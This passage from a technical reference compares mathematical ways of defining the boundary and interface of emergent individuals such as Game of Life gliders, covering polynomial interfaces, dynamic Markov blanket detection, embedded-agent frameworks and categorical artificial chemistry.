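In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer also tracked the density of gliders on grids with random starting states and explained it through their creation, persistence and destruction. On these grids the individual is missing at the start and appears later, whereas a polynomial tree includes its agent's first interface at the root. A thesis by Gaul extends the theory to a broader class of cellular automata and to a version in continuous space.

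### From cells to an interface

A rule that takes the closed system of cells and returns an interface for the pattern would connect the glider to the polynomials of the earlier sections. The interface would have to follow the pattern as it moves. Category theorists have been aware of this problem for some time. *Behavioral Mereology* (Smithe and Gavranović, 2019), a guest post on a mathematics blog, began by asking what human beings, large corporations, biological cells and gliders have in common.

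Martin Biehl argues in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* that gliders still have no place in the theory. Biehl considers the obvious approach of splitting the grid into two Moore machines, one for the glider and one for everything else, that reproduce the whole when connected. This fails because the split should appear and disappear with the glider, but a pair of machines is permanent. It also fails because no function can read off "the state of the glider" from the state of the grid. A grid can contain one glider at the top left and another where the first would be 17 steps later, in the shape it would have by then. These are two different states of what would count as the same glider, and a function can return only one of them.

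Returning all the gliders avoids the second problem. *Towards chemistries in dynamical systems* (2026) maps each state of the grid to a collection of gliders, much as a chemist might list the molecules in a flask. Changes to the grid then become reactions in which gliders appear, vanish or move. Movement needs its own kind of reaction, because if gliders only vanished and appeared, nothing would indicate which new glider continued which old one. The paper matches them by distance, since influence in the Game of Life spreads by only one cell per step. The dynamics never produce two different gliders within reach of one, which would make the matching ambiguous.

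This settles which glider is which, but a list of gliders is not yet an interface. The following sketch of one is original to this reference and uses the counts from Beer and colleagues. A glider has 16 configurations, since it comes in two shapes, each with four orientations and two mirror images. Let these be its positions. Let the directions at each position be the states of the 56 surrounding cells that affect its next step. With one more position for a glider that no longer exists, the interface is

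16y^{2^56} + y.

This polynomial stays the same however far the glider travels, and an undisturbed glider never leaves its first term. The glider's available inputs stay the same in kind as its boundary moves, so a model can have a moving boundary without a changing interface. The reverse is also possible, as when an eye changes its available inputs while its boundary stays in place. As the glider moves, a different set of 56 cells supplies the directions, so its movement belongs to the interaction pattern. Wiring with a memory, as in the prediction market, could keep track of which cells those are.

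The sketch has a serious defect because adding a box for the glider to the grid puts the glider in the world twice, once in its box and once in its 22 cells, and the cells already determine everything the box does. If we remove the 22 cells to avoid this, we must remove different ones as the glider moves and restore them all when it dies. None of the constructions in the earlier sections can do this, because each starts with a fixed set of boxes. Biehl similarly considers changeable wiring a promising way to describe a system that moves through another, but not yet enough for systems that appear, disappear, grow or replicate.

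For small grids, one can do the work by hand. Beer (2019), in *Bittorio revisited*, described a glider and its environment as two systems that constrain each other, listed every way each can respond to the other, and derived all the lives a glider can lead. This result is close to what the missing rule should return. But Beer already knew what a glider was, and the full analysis covers only sufficiently small universes.

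### Searching for a boundary

If no one knows beforehand what the patterns are, one needs a general test for boundaries. The leading candidate is the Markov blanket from the previous section, which makes the inside and the outside independent once it is known. With z for the variables inside, s for those outside and b for the blanket, the condition is

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b).

In a diagram whose arrows show direct influence, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

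In the Game of Life, on a grid with a random starting state, a cell's state at one moment depends on nine cells at the previous step, including the cell itself, and affects nine at the next step. Those nine also depend on 24 other cells at the present step. The cell's Markov blanket at that moment therefore has 9 + 9 + 24 = 42 variables. Every cell has such a blanket at every moment, even a cell far from any pattern, so having a blanket does not make something an individual.

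In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead make the same point with a simpler grid. They also propose preferring the blankets that give the simplest description of the whole system, and they let the blanket move. Earlier methods tied it to fixed components, so they could not handle a flame or an organism that exchanges matter with its surroundings.

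Beck and Ramstead's method labels every observed element as inside, boundary or outside at every moment. An element's label can change, but it must belong to the boundary before it can move from inside to outside. A few hidden variables summarise the inside, the boundary and the outside, and the inside and outside variables can't influence each other directly. An element's label determines which summary drives its behaviour. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the summaries until both settle. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the result that scored best on a combined measure of accuracy and simplicity.

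| System | What the algorithm found |
|---|---|
| Newton's cradle (five hanging balls that pass on a collision) | In the most common result, the object is whichever balls are swinging, on either side. |
| A burning fuse | The flame is the object and its front and back edges are the boundary. When the flame goes out, the object disappears. |
| The Lorenz attractor (a point moving chaotically around two lobes) | The point is "object" near one lobe, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. |
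| A simulated cell made of attracting and repelling particles | There are five objects: the initial disorder, two stages of the membrane and two stages of the nucleus. |

The fuse is the best evidence that a moving boundary can be found without specifying where it is. The flame moves through the fuse like a glider through the grid, leaving its material behind, and the labels follow it. An older method with static blankets would have kept the object's boundary around the same part of the fuse. On the cradle, such a method picked out the middle ball regardless of how the balls were moving.

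The other two cases are less encouraging. The Lorenz system is a single point with no inside or outside, but the algorithm still sorts its path into object, boundary and environment. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading this as one object that changes its identity. In the simulated cell, the membrane gets a new label when it develops rotating appendages, so the algorithm treats it as two objects, though a biologist would probably call it one membrane at two stages. The algorithm can therefore find a boundary at each moment without determining what stays the same when an individual changes. Any claim that an agent changed its *own* boundary depends on knowing what stayed the same.

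Test 2 shows another gap in the version of the method that Beck and Ramstead tested, which can follow a boundary through the data but cannot represent the object's activity as the reason the boundary moved. In the general version, the boundary's own variables influence how the labels change, so what happens at the edge can move the edge. The tested version drops this influence to make the calculation manageable. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that it is unreliable for prediction, partly because the labels drift towards randomness when no data arrive.

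### Can a blanket follow something that moves?

Abram Demski argued in the forum post *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) that the Markov blanket approach fails for anything that reacts to its surroundings. He credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, and in a physical model each variable belongs to a particular place and time.

This causes no trouble for a glider in empty space. We know which cells it will occupy at every step, so we can mark them all in advance and put a blanket around them. But if another pattern might strike the glider and turn it, the cells it occupies at step 20 depend on the collision. Beer and colleagues confirm that a glider's direction can depend on its surroundings. A set large enough to cover every path it might take also includes a lot of empty grid, and a smaller set may miss the glider. Learning which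 way it went doesn't help, because having a blanket is a property of the whole probability model, not of a single run.

One could add a variable for "the state of the glider, wherever it is", but Demski replies that a modeller with such a variable has already found the agent and no longer needs a blanket to locate it.

Beck and Ramstead don't discuss this argument, but their method partly answers it. Their summaries are variables of the "wherever it is" kind, and the labels connect them to different elements as the object moves. The modeller provides room for objects without specifying which elements form them or how many objects there are. For the simulated cell, the model had room for eleven objects and the algorithm used five. This weakens Demski's dilemma, because providing an empty slot takes much less than finding an agent.

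However, the method does not test whether the system really has a blanket. It requires the inside and outside summaries to have no direct influence on each other, so every description it considers has a blanket, and it finds the best of these. The Lorenz point shows that the method will produce an inside and an outside even for something that has neither.

Other critics have attacked the use of blankets in the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference. Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai, in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), showed that different papers had used non-equivalent definitions of the Markov blanket, and gave counterexamples to a central step of the original argument. Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), distinguished using a blanket as a tool for reasoning about a model from treating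 it as a real boundary in the world. They argued that moving from the first to the second takes philosophical assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply.

Beck and Ramstead reply that many of the criticisms apply to static blankets, and that some disappear when the theory describes whole paths instead of long-run averages. They concede that calling something an object has no special metaphysical significance, but say that good labels are useful for prediction and for compressing data.

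Most of the objection by Bruineberg and colleagues therefore still applies. The person running the algorithm chooses what to measure, how many objects to allow and how complex each may be. Within those choices, the dynamics determine where the boundary goes. So the method passes the weaker version of test 5, which lets an author define what counts as a boundary, but not the strict version.

### When the environment runs the agent

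A different approach is to put the agent inside the world from the beginning and study how well it can do there. In *Redrawing the Boundary between Organism and Environment*, Taylor (2004) recommended that artificial life researchers model organism and environment as a single dynamical system, which makes the boundary between them less distinct. Evolution would then consist of genomes gaining control over their local part of that system.

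In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring applied a similar idea to the theory of ideal agents. They defined what they call the first formal measure of intelligence for agents fully embedded in their environment. The environment computes the agent, limits its time and memory, and can modify any part of it, so the agent has none of the protected channels that AIXI relies on.

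But to measure an agent's intelligence, someone has to specify which program is the agent before the environment starts running it. After the environment has rewritten that program, someone still has to decide whether the result is the same agent, a damaged one or a new one. The framework allows any change to the boundary but provides no way to locate it afterwards.

The automaton in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* is more useful here because its definition contains part of the missing rule. The paper considers worlds that can run any program and in which each location depends only on a few others, with the Game of Life as its example. The boundary of any finite set of cells is the set of outside cells whose present states, together with those of the cells in the set, determine what the cells in the set do next. A single cell has a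 boundary of eight cells. The glider's 22 cells have a boundary of 24 cells for one step ahead and 56 for two.

The agent consists of cells for its internal state, inputs and outputs. The paper proves that if the inputs coincide with the boundary of the internal state for some number of steps, the rest of the world behaves like an ordinary environment that the agent can only partly observe. This derives an interface from a closed system without assuming special channels.

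The definition gives the interface of a fixed set of cells, not of a pattern that moves across them. If we choose the 22 cells that a glider occupies at the start, all its live cells have left them by step 12, and the "agent" is a blank patch of grid that still has a boundary. The definition works well for an agent that stays within its region for as long as it runs, as a program stays within a computer's memory. To follow a glider, the choice of cells would have to change from step to step, and the definition has no rule for changing it.

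### A chemistry without space

Varela's simulated cell makes the pieces of its own wall, so a general mathematics of production might explain how boundaries form. *First Steps towards Categorical Algebraic Artificial Chemistry* (March 2026), by Pratt-Johns, Smithe and colleagues, is a step toward such a mathematics. Smithe also wrote *Polynomial Life*.

The Flask construction turns an algebraic rule for combining things into a random process. The state of the process records how many molecules of each kind are present. At each step, some molecules collide at random and the rule replaces them with others. If the molecules are strings of letters and the rule joins them end to end, "ab" and "ba" combine into "abba". One formula covers infinitely many reactions, so the modeler never lists the possible molecules.

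Flask generalises a 1990s model by Walter Fontana and Leo Buss in which molecules are small computer programs that act on one another. In that line of work, groups of molecules that keep producing one another formed without anyone designing them. These self-maintaining organisations resemble the closed network that autopoiesis requires.

Pratt-Johns and colleagues say that Flask can't yet produce the other half of autopoiesis, a structure that the system maintains against a disorderly environment. Any molecule in the flask can collide with any other, so there are no distances between molecules, and nothing can be inside or outside a wall. Flask can't express even Maturana and Varela's original model. As a next step, Pratt-Johns and colleagues propose giving the components a space that affects how they interact.

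The polynomial grid could supply one. Niu and Spivak allow the cells of an automaton to have any set of states, so each cell could hold a molecule. If M is the set of all molecules, with one that stands for empty space, every cell has the interface

My^{M^8},

since it shows its own molecule and receives those of its eight neighbours. Molecules would then react only with what is next to them. (The updates would have to be random, as in Flask, and neighbouring cells would need some way to agree on which of them takes part in a reaction.) Whether a membrane would form on such a grid and repair itself depends on the chemistry, and the choice of interface does not settle it. If one did form, it could enclose new molecules, grow and divide while every cell kept the same polynomial.
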